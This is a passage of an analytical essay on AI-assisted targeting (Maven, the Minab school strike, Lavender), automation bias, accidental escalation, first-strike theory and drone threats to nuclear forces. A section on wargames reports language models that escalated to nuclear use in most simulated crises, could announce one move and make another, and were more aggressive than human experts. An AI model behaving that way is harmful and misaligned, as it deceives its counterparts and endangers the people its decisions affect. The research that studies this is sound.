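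Preparation before the war matters even more. If each target needs four hours of staff time, a thousand targets need 4,000 hours. Doing all of that on the first day would take 167 people working around the clock. Twenty people working ten hours a day could do it in the 20 days before the war. At least some of the first day's targets came from old files, but no published data show how many, or how many of those anyone had checked recently. Without that information, the strike rate isn't enough to judge how rushed the reviews were.

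The numbers have other weaknesses. Some accounts give 13,000 as the number of strikes and others as the number of targets, though one target can need several strikes. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the number of targets a force can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has within range. Stanley says that Maven helped conduct the strikes throughout the campaign, but he doesn't say that it proposed every target.

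Speed was clearly a goal. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, credited AI tools with letting his forces "make faster decisions than the enemy", according to Fair Observer. Noah Sylvia, a specialist at the British think tank RUSI, said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. If so, commanders use some of the time that software saves to produce more targets.

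### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike that killed* reports 157 dead identified by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy compound. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a military facility. Officers at Central Command then produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings of the military's investigation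 reported by The New York Times (2026).

So the error was in the records before Maven processed them. Investigators have tried to establish why nobody caught it. The officials quoted by the Los Angeles Times describe several smaller failures that added up. The order for a massive first day shortened the reviews. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, which cut the team at Central Command from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. The officials also say that some staff relied too much on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why staff expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

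CNN's reporting points to a somewhat different failure. According to the version published by KEYT, a Californian television station, senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises the same reporting, says the alerts were built into the platform used to develop targets.

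The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. In one, staff trusted a machine too much, waiting for a warning that never came, while in the other, commanders saw a warning and overruled it. Both could have happened, at different stages or in different programs, and probably only the full report can settle the question. The Pentagon has not published that report. In October 2026 officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Senator Tim Kaine asks in a letter why the school stayed on the target list for years after the warning (Office of Senator Tim Kaine, 2026).

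The evidence so far supports calling AI a contributing factor at Minab, mainly because of the speed it allowed and the trust some staff placed in it. It doesn't show that an algorithm selected the school and classified it as a base. It also doesn't show that a slower process would have saved the children, since the entry had gone uncorrected for years without any time pressure. The officials are unsure whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have prevented the deaths.

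The duty to check still applies. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike cannot be called a blameless mistake, because the military must take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another at Lamerd were war crimes.

### Trusting the machine too much

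*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop checking it for errors. It takes two forms. People may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or follow the machine's advice even when other evidence in front of them contradicts it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?*, a 1999 laboratory study by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, demonstrated both forms of automation bias. Students used a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed about four events in ten, while those without it missed almost none. When the aid recommended a wrong action, most students using it followed the recommendation, even though their instruments showed otherwise. The participants were students, not trained officers, but the result explains why having a person formally approve every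 target may add less protection than expected.

This bias also depends on experience. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among those who knew more. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a similar pattern over the life of a technology. Users overrate it at first out of enthusiasm, and may later underrate it after it has improved. On that view, the most dangerous period is when armies adopt software quickly and few of their staff have seen it fail. This would fit Central Command in 2026, where Maven had spread quickly, though this is a guess about what its staff were thinking.

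The best-known account of hasty human review concerns Israel's war in Gaza, where the Israeli military used several connected programs. According to *The hyperwar is here* (Khan and Kumar, 2026), Alchemist combined surveillance data, Fire Factory sorted possible targets, Gospel proposed buildings to bomb, and Lavender listed people suspected of being militants and linked them to places, often their homes. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Israel's military disputed this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts examined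 each target independently.

Formal rules can coexist with the practice the officers described. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* says that an analyst judged whether the software's suggestion qualified as a target, and a more senior officer then confirmed the strike. Two approvals are a real safeguard, but they offer almost no protection if each person assumes the other has looked at the evidence. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

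Lavender's task was also much harder than recognising a bomber, because a militant may look exactly like his neighbour, so its error rate is a poor guide to errors in attacks on airfields. The reported 20 seconds for human approval are more relevant, because they suggest that approval can become perfunctory when a machine produces names faster than people can check them.

### What faster targeting achieved in Iran

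In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an August 2026 essay in the magazine *Noema*, John Arquilla argues that American generals keep hoping to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, a strategy that has failed for a century, and that AI did not make it work as they had hoped. He lists Korea, Vietnam and Iraq as earlier disappointments but allows that bombing helped in Kosovo in 1999. In Iran, American forces hit around 500 targets a day in the first weeks, and the government did not give in. *In Iran, air power fails America once again* (Arquilla, 2026), written in April during the war, makes much the same case, that advances in AI had not made the tactic work.

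The outcome fits his argument. Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) notes that Iran's regime remained in place in June and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that the destruction had so little effect on this because Iran was fighting for its existence and could endure heavy losses. The United States had less at stake, a difference that a longer target list could not change, and it tired of the disruption to shipping.

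In a Small Wars Journal analysis, Schmitt agrees that bombing is a poor way to remove a threat to shipping, because the threat deters ships even when there is little military power behind it. But he thinks air power can still be useful. In his view, the United States failed to build on the tempo and scale of its first strikes, which gave Iran time to recover.

Arquilla's argument about AI itself is weaker. He divides the day by 500 targets and concludes that each got just under three minutes of thought, which ignores reviewers working in parallel and the work done before the war. He also says the deaths at Minab were blamed on AI's use of old data, which goes further than the reported findings.

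For a preemptive attack, Iran's ability to keep firing matters more than its government's survival. Pentagon planners had looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, and Israel attacked as well. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region during the 39-day conflict, according to Foreign Affairs. It also destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. The opening attack was very fast and used the best targeting software then in use, but it did not come close to disarming a country with far weaker air defences than Russia or China.

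### How automated forces could escalate by accident

Accidental escalation differs from a deliberate first strike because no leader chooses it. Suppose two rivals patrol a disputed stretch of sea with armed drones, and both have programmed them to return fire. The software on one drone misclassifies a flare as a missile launch, and the drone fires. The other side's drones detect a real attack and shoot back, and nearby ships on both sides switch their defences to automatic. After the first error, every machine has worked as designed. By the time an officer studies the screen, the two forces are exchanging fire, and each government can see the other's shots much more clearly than the error that started the exchange.

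A human crew could make the same mistake about the flare, but people often hesitate, ask for instructions or decide that one odd shot was an accident. Each of these pauses gives somebody a chance to stop the exchange, and that chance is lost when software removes the pauses to gain a few seconds in combat.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also gives reasons for doubt. Armies want weapons that work, test them strictly and hesitate to adopt systems they cannot fully check. Leaders dislike limiting their own options and usually want to control how a conflict escalates. But the article acknowledges that armed forces tolerate known weaknesses in their computer networks, which makes this caution less reassuring. No war is known to have started through a clash of automated forces, so most of the evidence comes from games.

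### Wargames and simulated crises

The best-known of these is a wargame that RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Human players played the United States, China and other countries in a future East Asian crisis where all sides had widespread AI and autonomous weapons. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much freedom their machines had, so a setting meant to save time became a signal to the enemy. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, since an attacker puts fewer lives at risk by shooting at a machine.

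This was one game about technology that didn't yet exist, and the machines behaved as the designers assumed they would. It shows one way escalation could happen but gives no estimate of how likely that is. A game with slower or better-supervised machines might have ended differently.

Later studies used language models as the players. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight imaginary countries in simplified conflicts and found that all five models tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are now several generations old. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on how the scenario was worded.

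Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer experiment in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers that would have revealed their ranking. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew that this was an accident, much as in a real crisis.

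At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, according to figures from Payne that Arquilla quotes. Those percentages correspond to 20 and 16 games. Full strategic attack was rare. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

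Deadlines changed the results considerably. In some scenarios a state would lose unless it met a goal by a set time, while others were open-ended. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline, becoming much more willing to escalate as defeat approached. Claude won every open-ended game against its rivals but only a third of those with deadlines. A player that expects to lose by waiting has a reason to act early, and in these games that was enough to change how the same model behaved. The deadlines applied only within the scenarios and did not give the models less time to think, so the experiment does not measure the effect of hurried decisions.

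Each pair of models met only six times, so the win rates are rough. The games had winners, and Payne reports that 86 per cent ended in a knockout, so the format may have encouraged models to play for victory where a real leader would settle for avoiding disaster. No humans played, so nobody knows whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Arquilla concludes that AI feels no moral abhorrence of nuclear war, but the study recorded only moves in a game and the text that went with them. The study gives officials good reason to test such a model before letting it advise on a crisis. It offers much less evidence about software that guides drones, which does not weigh threats or choose between war and peace.

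### Whether automation can give leaders more time

Faster machines can also leave people with more time. If a radar gives 15 minutes' warning of an attack and staff need ten minutes to confirm it and prepare options, the commander has five minutes to decide. If software cuts the staff work to two minutes, she has 13. Similarly, before a war, a government that can prepare a strike in a day can go on negotiating for longer than one that needs three weeks, because it doesn't have to commit so early.

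Software can also improve the checks. After Minab, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Some users had wrongly believed that Maven already did this. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions have already caught some anomalies. They will help only if commanders stop when warned, and according to CNN, commanders did not do so in February.

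Commanders decide how to use the time that automation saves. They can use it to check the evidence, or they can demand the answer sooner and move on to the next target. A rival's speed can also cancel the gain. If automation saves eight minutes but the attack arrives ten minutes earlier, commanders have two minutes less to decide. In Iran, the Pentagon could choose the day of its attack and had software that cut list-making from hours to minutes, but the officials who investigated Minab found that the planners had still run short of time.

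## Why exposed forces can tempt both sides to strike first

A government can start a war it doesn't want if it fears that waiting would be worse. Schelling (1958) analyzed that fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, written for RAND. The paper became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, reissued as Schelling (1980).

### The burglar and the spiral of fear

Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on without end. Either might fire in self-defence, even though the other would only have fired for the same reason.

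Two armed states can get into the same position in four steps:

1. Both prefer peace to war, even to a war that they would begin with a successful surprise attack.
2. Surprise is an advantage, so if there is going to be a war, each would rather attack first than second.
3. Each sees some chance that the other will attack anyway, out of ambition, error or confusion.
4. Each knows that the other has the same worry, which seems to be a further reason to expect an attack.

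Schelling's calculation shows that these fears need not feed on each other until somebody strikes. Between calm, well-informed governments, they either change nothing or lead straight to war. Schelling gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He also assumed that both sides knew how likely each was to attack without good reason. With these values, waiting is better as long as the chance of such an attack by the other side is below 50 per cent. If the chance is 20 per cent on both sides, both wait, and each can work out that the other will wait, so the other's fear gives neither side a further reason to attack. If it is 80 per cent for one side, the other should attack to forestall it, and since both can see this, both attack.

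A gradual build-up requires people or equipment that make mistakes under pressure. A frightened householder may shoot by accident, and his visible nervousness makes the burglar more nervous. Schelling's other example is a warning system whose operators can confuse attacking planes with seagulls. If they demand less evidence before raising the alarm, they miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, and a false alarm might trigger a real attack. As the danger grows, each side has good reason to demand less evidence, which makes it more dangerous to the other, so two sensible governments can push each other towards a war that neither has chosen.

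### A simple threshold for striking first

Suppose peace is worth N to a government, striking first is worth S, and being struck first is worth W. The government believes that the other side will strike with probability p. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)N + pW on average, and striking first looks better when

p > (N − S)/(N − W).

Suppose a government values peace at 0 and being struck first at −100. If it values striking first at −60, because the war would still be terrible, it does better to strike only when it puts the chance of being attacked above 60 per cent. If new weapons improve the value of striking first to −20, this threshold falls to 20 per cent. A government that sees a 30 per cent chance of attack would then strike instead of waiting, even though its rival's intentions have not changed. The rival may have bought the same weapons, and a government that knows its rival's threshold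 has fallen has reason to raise its own estimate of the chance of attack.

The formula also distinguishes fear from ambition as a motive for attacking. If S is higher than N, the government gains by attacking whatever its rival intends, which is aggression. If S is no higher than W, it gains nothing by striking first, however much it fears an attack.

Small daily risks add up over a long crisis. A 2 per cent chance of attack each day comes to about 25 per cent over two weeks. A government whose threshold for striking first was 20 per cent, and which expected the crisis to last that long, would do better to strike on the first day. When Schelling let his two players take turns, whoever moved first likewise attacked at once if the total risk was too high.

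The formula makes striking look somewhat more attractive than Schelling's own version does, because it assumes that a government that decides to strike always strikes first, while Schelling allowed for both sides attacking at once. With his values, the formula gives a threshold of 33 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in his calculation.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is retaliation, since the value of striking first depends on what weapons the victim has left. If those weapons could wreck the attacker's cities, S falls close to W and the threshold approaches 100 per cent. The *Introduction* to the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable raises the worry, however, that an attacker using conventional weapons might expect a nuclear-armed victim to hesitate before replying with nuclear weapons. That expectation, which could be badly wrong, would raise the attacker's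 estimate of S.

No government knows these numbers. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, cites earlier work finding that states won 73 per cent of the wars they started in the 1800s but only 33 per cent of those they started after 1945. If most of the leaders who started these wars expected to win, they often overestimated what attacking would achieve. Some may have knowingly accepted poor odds, so the figures are only a rough measure of misjudgement.

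Political concerns can keep a government from attacking even when it would gain militarily, as they did with Israel in 1973. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, suggests that a strong moral aversion to starting wars was probably the main reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly after 1945. One can account for such concerns by lowering S, but the threshold then depends mostly on a political judgement that the formula can't provide.

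States can also make a deal instead of fighting. Suppose two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 15. Each can then expect 35 from fighting, so both could accept any division that gives each at least that much. If striking first adds 10 to what a state can expect from fighting, each will demand at least 45, and far fewer divisions will satisfy both. If it adds more than 15, no division will. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page on this kind of bargaining, holds that first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out every deal. Smaller advantages still leave less room for compromise, so they can contribute to wars with other main causes.

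### What drones change

Large military aircraft are few and concentrated at a small number of bases, as the American B-1s were at RAF Fairford. When one attack could destroy many of them, each side sees more to gain from striking first and more to lose from being struck first, which lowers the threshold for a preemptive attack.

How far the threshold falls depends on what the aircraft contribute to a war. Russia lost about a dozen aircraft in Operation Spiderweb and sent bombers against Ukraine again within a week. A similar loss might move S from −60 to −55, which would lower the threshold only from 60 to 55 per cent. The drop to 20 per cent in the example above would require weapons that could decide a war, and no drone attack so far has had that effect.

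Short warning can make false alarms more likely, which is Schelling's problem with the seagull. If a base has six minutes of warning, its guards can't confirm much before they act, so they may have to respond to weak evidence, such as an unknown van or a small drone near the fence. Suppose 200 drones stray near bomber bases in a year, none of them hostile. If guards mistake one in 100 for an attack, they will have two false alarms a year, and if they mistake one in 20, they will have ten. But the usual result would be a destroyed hobby drone or a hurried take-off. A false alarm would lead to war only if commanders or leaders had already decided to answer such alarms by attacking another country, or if a rival mistook the hurried take-off for preparation to attack.

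Secrecy about drones makes it hard for a government to reassure its rival that it isn't about to attack. Schelling discusses President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal of 1955, under which the superpowers would have let each other photograph their territory from the air. He thought the proposal was valuable partly because a state gains when its enemy can see that no attack is coming. Aerial photographs can show missile silos and rows of bombers, but not whether a warehouse near an airfield contains drones. A government without hidden drones therefore can't easily prove that it has none, and one that has them can't display them as a deterrent without telling its rival where to search.

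### Two arguments about autonomous weapons

Physicist Jürgen Altmann and international relations scholar Frank Sauer argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, published in *Survival* in 2017, that autonomous weapons would make crises less stable. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and their article calls for a ban.

Altmann and Sauer expect trouble partly from accidents between swarms that react faster than people can intervene. They also think that autonomous weapons would make deliberate attacks more tempting, for three reasons:

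- uncrewed weapons put no soldiers of the attacker's own at risk, which lowers the political cost of using force;
- small drones can be cheap and expendable;
- a swarm can attack from many directions at once, which makes it hard to stop.

They accept that none of these is radically new by itself, and that a weapon isn't necessarily used more because it is cheap. But they think the combination, and above all the swarm, would reward the side that attacks first.

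In the threshold model, low cost and pilot safety make any attack more attractive, whether or not the rival is about to strike, so they explain a greater readiness to use force better than they explain preemption. They also don't require autonomy, since Spiderweb's pilots controlled cheap drones from thousands of kilometres away. The third reason, the difficulty of stopping a swarm, bears most directly on preemption, because a government that can't stop the other side's attack has more to lose by waiting. Autonomy matters more to this reason than to the other two, because it lets a few people launch many drones at once and frees the drones from radio signals that could reveal them.

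Altmann and Sauer note that very small drones carry a few hundred grams at most, so an attacker may have little confidence in disarming a nuclear power with them. They worry more about attacks on antennas, sensors or political leaders, and about the distrust that even the possibility of such attacks would cause. They also say the escalation they describe would not happen if only one side had autonomous weapons.

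*Artificial Intelligence: A Threat to Strategic Stability* (Johnson, 2020) starts from the nuclear rivalry between the United States and China. James Johnson, then a researcher at the Middlebury Institute, describes four uses for drone swarms. They could track mobile missiles, help other weapons reach their targets, hunt submarines, and knock out defences ahead of a larger attack. Israel's opening attack on Iran in June 2025 came closest to the last of these, but it did not need a swarm of self-coordinating drones.

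Johnson's central point is that a government might lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons because it believes swarms could destroy those weapons, even if the swarms could not. In the model, S and W are beliefs, and the two sides may hold different ones. A swarm's owner may know that it works badly and have no plan to use it, while a rival that has seen only the publicity prepares for an effective attack.

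Johnson expects the weaker nuclear power to feel the most pressure. This seems to contradict Altmann and Sauer's view of one-sided cases, but both claims may be right because they describe different dangers. Two swarms can't clash if only one side has them, but a state without swarms can still fear losing its missiles to an opponent's.

The technical side of Johnson's argument is weaker, as he partly acknowledges. Some experts he cites doubted that swarms could reliably hunt submarines within a decade, because of their limited batteries, sensors and communications. He also treats AI as strengthening existing trends towards faster war rather than creating them. The argument from perception is plausible but hard to test, since governments rarely publish their fears. Misperception could also make a government less tempted to strike early, if it overestimated its shelters and felt safer than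 it was.

### Doubt about who attacked

A ballistic missile's path shows where it was launched, but a quadcopter's path may lead only to an abandoned van, and the quadcopter's parts are on sale in many countries. Johnson adds that loitering munitions could make attacks harder to detect and trace because they can stay in the air for so long. Nobody has publicly established who flew the drones over Barksdale Air Force Base in March 2026.

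An attacker who expects to remain unknown has less to fear from retaliation. In a crisis, the victim will probably blame its obvious rival. If it is 70 per cent sure that the rival was responsible, striking back carries a 30 per cent chance of starting a war with a country that did nothing. Waiting for proof avoids that mistake but leaves the victim exposed if the attack was the start of a larger one.

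The temptation to strike first gives third parties an opportunity. Schelling, drawing on the work of Arthur Lee Burns, notes that a mischievous outsider could provoke a war between two states by an act of "ambiguous authorship". Cheap drones put such an act within reach of more countries and groups than bombers or missiles did.

Anonymity is less useful for a first strike. Smuggling a hundred drones to several bases involves suppliers, drivers and telephone records, any of which may lead investigators to the attacker. A government that had destroyed part of an enemy's bomber force would also usually have to follow up with missiles or aircraft before the remaining bombers could retaliate, which would reveal its identity. Ukraine claimed responsibility for Spiderweb the same day. Doubt about the attacker is therefore a greater danger after a small act of sabotage during a tense period than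 after an attack meant to disarm an enemy.

### How often fear has led states to attack first

Preemptive wars have been rare, which suggests that reciprocal fear is not a common cause of war. In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined wars between states since 1816 and found three that were preemptive, meaning that the attacker acted mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. A Carnegie Council essay on striking first lists the three as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967.

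Even these cases are debatable. Historians still dispute how much of the First World War was due to fear of being attacked and how much to German ambition. China entered the Korean War in 1950, months after the fighting began, as American-led forces were approaching its border. Only the Six-Day War began with a surprise strike on parked aircraft, the kind of attack that worries air forces today.

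According to Carnegie Council, such wars are so rare partly because governments in a political conflict can seldom tell whether the other side is mobilising for attack or defence. In the model, this uncertainty usually keeps p below the threshold, so a government has good reason to wait another day.

Lindley's count combines preemptive and preventive wars. He examined 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and estimates that 29 per cent, or about 23, were one or the other. His data don't include how soon the attacker expected to be attacked, so he can't separate the two kinds. He counts a war as preemptive or preventive when a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it, though such a state may have attacked for some other reason. If this count and the earlier one are both roughly right, most of Lindley's cases were preventive. Wars would then start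 fairly often from fear, but seldom from fear of an attack within days or weeks.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues instead that preemption seems rare because people remember too few of the cases. But it uses the word loosely, which increases the number of cases. It even describes the wartime American project to build an atomic bomb as a "preemptive race" against Germany.

A stronger reply to Reiter is that a list of wars leaves out the crises that ended peacefully. Some governments may have come close to striking first and then found another way out. Others knew the danger and spent heavily on submarines, shelters and warning systems, which may help explain why there were so few preemptive wars. Reiter's count would then show that states can manage the danger, but not that the danger was small. He also counts only wars in which fear of imminent attack was the main motive, so he leaves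 out wars in which that fear was a lesser one.

Research on a broader theory gives Reiter some support. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that wars become more likely when technology makes attacking easier and cheaper. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) tested this on European wars and found only mixed support. The test bears only indirectly on first strikes, because weapons that make it easier to conquer territory don't necessarily reward the side that shoots first.

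Three cases are too few to show how the rate of preemptive war changes with technology. They do show that a forecast of frequent preemptive wars needs evidence of a large change, and the low price of drones is not such evidence.

### Were the attacks of 2025 and 2026 preemptive?

None of the recent attacks clearly meets the strict definition of preemption.

| Event | Circumstances | Classification |
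|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025 | More than three years into a full-scale war | Part of a war under way; at most operational preemption |
| Israel's attack on Iran, June 2025 | Opened a war, mainly over a nuclear weapon that Iran had not built | Preventive |
| American and Israeli attack on Iran, February 2026 | Opened a new war, at a time the attackers chose | Probably preventive |
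| Iran's attacks on American bases, from 28 February 2026 | Followed the American and Israeli attack | Retaliation in a war under way |
| Drones over Barksdale, March 2026 | No known weapons or damage | Not an attack |
| Suspected plot near RAF Fairford, September 2026 | Police made arrests before any attack; purpose unproven | Too uncertain to classify |

The February 2026 attack is the hardest to classify. From what is publicly known about the planning, Washington could choose the day, which fits prevention better than preemption of an imminent Iranian attack. Evidence that Iran was about to strike would change the classification.

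An attack within a preventive war can also be preemptive. Israel did not need to start a war in June 2025 to stop an imminent Iranian attack. But once it had decided to start one, it had good reason to hit Iran's missile launchers before Iran could use them to retaliate.

These cases fit Reiter's finding that preemptive wars are rare, but they are a poor test of Schelling's theory because none involved two governments at peace that each believed the other might be about to destroy its forces. The attacks show that hidden drones can help open a war, but they are not evidence that fear of drones can start one.

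### Dispersal and drones for retaliation

Anything that helps forces survive an attack raises the threshold again. Schelling compares 200 bombers that are safe from attack with 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Either force would have about 200 bombers left to retaliate with, though the larger one looks far more impressive in peacetime.

If a government in the model starts with the low threshold of 20 per cent, then spreads out its aircraft and builds shelters, its loss from being struck first might fall from 100 to 40, which would raise its threshold to 50 per cent. If its rival does the same, the government also gains less by attacking, and with S at −35 its threshold is about 88 per cent. Each side's precautions also make the other safer, because a government that can safely wait is less likely to attack in a panic. The effect is clearest if dispersal is routine,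 because bombers that scatter only in a crisis can alarm a rival.

Cheap drones could help as well. The *Introduction* says that rivals may use new technologies to restore the balance between them, but that how they would do this is "not yet fully apparent". They could, for example, scatter a large stock of long-range drones among so many sheds and lorries that no first strike could find them all. A thousand drones at the price of the American LUCAS would cost 35 million dollars, little more than the estimated cost of one shelter for a B-21 bomber. In 2026, Iran kept launching drones for weeks after a very heavy opening attack, which suggests that this can work.

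Such a force could inflict only limited punishment. If a quarter of the thousand drones survived the first strike and one in ten of those got through, 25 would arrive, each carrying about 18 kilograms of explosive. They could shut down an oil refinery or damage several radars, but that would probably not deter a government that believed its survival was at stake.

Stocks of drones can also frighten a rival. Schelling considers a weapon that can hurt only people, and can't damage the other side's forces, to be profoundly defensive, because its owner gains nothing by using it first. Drones don't fit this description, since the same model can hit a power station or a parked bomber. A slow long-range drone is more useful for retaliation than for surprise, while a quadcopter hidden beside an enemy airfield is better suited to a surprise attack. A government that wanted its drones to calm a crisis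 would therefore do better to keep long-range ones on its own territory, although its rival would still have to consider that it might use them first.

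## Whether drones could disarm a nuclear power

Small drones can destroy bombers on the ground, and they could probably damage submarines in port and wreck warning radars. They can do little to missiles in silos and almost nothing to submarines at sea. Russia, the United States and China could still retaliate with those weapons, so drones alone could not disarm them today. A country that keeps a small nuclear force at one or two sites is much more vulnerable.

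Planners sort the targets of a counterforce attack by how much blast they can withstand. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg, 2026) lists large air bases, harbours, radars and early-warning sites as "soft" targets. The "hard" targets are mainly long-range missiles in silos, and may include hardened command posts. A drone carrying a few kilograms of explosive threatens mostly soft targets.

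### Bombers

Starchak (2025) explains in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that a bomber is hard to attack only while it is flying, and that constant patrols wear out aircraft and crews. An air force can instead keep some bombers ready to take off within minutes, but then it needs a warning system that detects the attack in time and a reliable way to pass on the order. Starchak thinks this is virtually impossible for Russia, which has few warning satellites and no radars abroad. More satellites would not have helped against Spiderweb, because they are designed to detect missiles, not quadcopters launched from a lorry.

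Russia also has few places to base its bombers. The Tu-95 and Tu-160 need a runway at least 3,000 metres long, and only about a quarter of Russia's roughly 100 military airfields have one. Starchak finds that just four were suitable as permanent bases for the bombers. After Ukrainian drones repeatedly hit the Engels base, Russia moved some bombers to Belaya and Olenya, where Spiderweb later destroyed them.

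American bombers are also vulnerable to drones. The drones over Barksdale Air Force Base in March 2026 came in waves of 12 to 15 and stayed for up to four hours, according to Adevărul's *Cine spionează bazele americane ce găzduiesc triada nucleară a SUA*, a Romanian summary of American reporting. They spread over sensitive parts of the base, which houses nuclear-capable B-52s and the headquarters of the Air Force's Global Strike Command. Armed drones on the same flight paths could have threatened aircraft and commanders at the same time.

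Russia would keep most of its arsenal even if it lost every bomber. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* assigns 586 of Russia's estimated 2,832 strategic warheads to bombers, or about a fifth. Starchak's lower figure of 12 to 13 per cent counts aircraft and missiles rather than warheads. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, says in Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* (2025) that bombers play "at best a supporting role" in retaliation. He thinks their main use is to show that Russia is ready to act.

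### Silos, mobile launchers and submarines

A drone could reach a missile silo as easily as an airfield, since silos don't move, but it could do little damage to one. Pimpale (2026) notes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. A quadcopter's explosive charge would barely damage the silo door. Drones might delay a launch by damaging antennas or attacking crews on the road, but they wouldn't destroy the missile.

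Mobile launchers, which Russia and China both have, are easy to destroy but hard to find. Starchak points out that the coordinates of Russia's missile bases are known, so drones could threaten launchers parked there. Once the launchers disperse, the attacker has to find them again and track them until a weapon arrives. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes nearly four hours to travel 700 kilometres, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could by then be 150 kilometres from where a satellite detected it. If a quadcopter is released 7 kilometres away, the launcher has time to move only about 4 kilometres, but the attacker would have had to predict which forest the launcher would be in. Loitering munitions reduce the problem because they can search for launchers themselves, if they survive long enough over defended territory.

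Mobile missile launchers and the systems used to hunt them both keep improving. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) calls this coevolution, because each side adapts to the other's changes. An assessment of which side is ahead can therefore go out of date quickly.

Missile submarines are practically invulnerable when hidden deep in the ocean, but a drone can reach one in port or on the surface on its way to sea. Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, reports that the US Navy is looking for defences against drone swarms, mines and anti-tank rockets fired from the shore. Ukraine says it damaged a Russian submarine with an underwater drone at Novorossiysk, on the Black Sea, in 2025. It was not a missile submarine, since Russia's belong to its Northern and Pacific fleets, but the attack suggests that a defended harbour offers limited protection.

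Britain can launch nuclear weapons only from its four missile submarines, and it keeps one of them at sea at all times. A perfect attack on its harbours could destroy the other three, but the one at sea would still carry enough warheads to devastate an enemy's cities.

### Why damaging a force is different from disarming it

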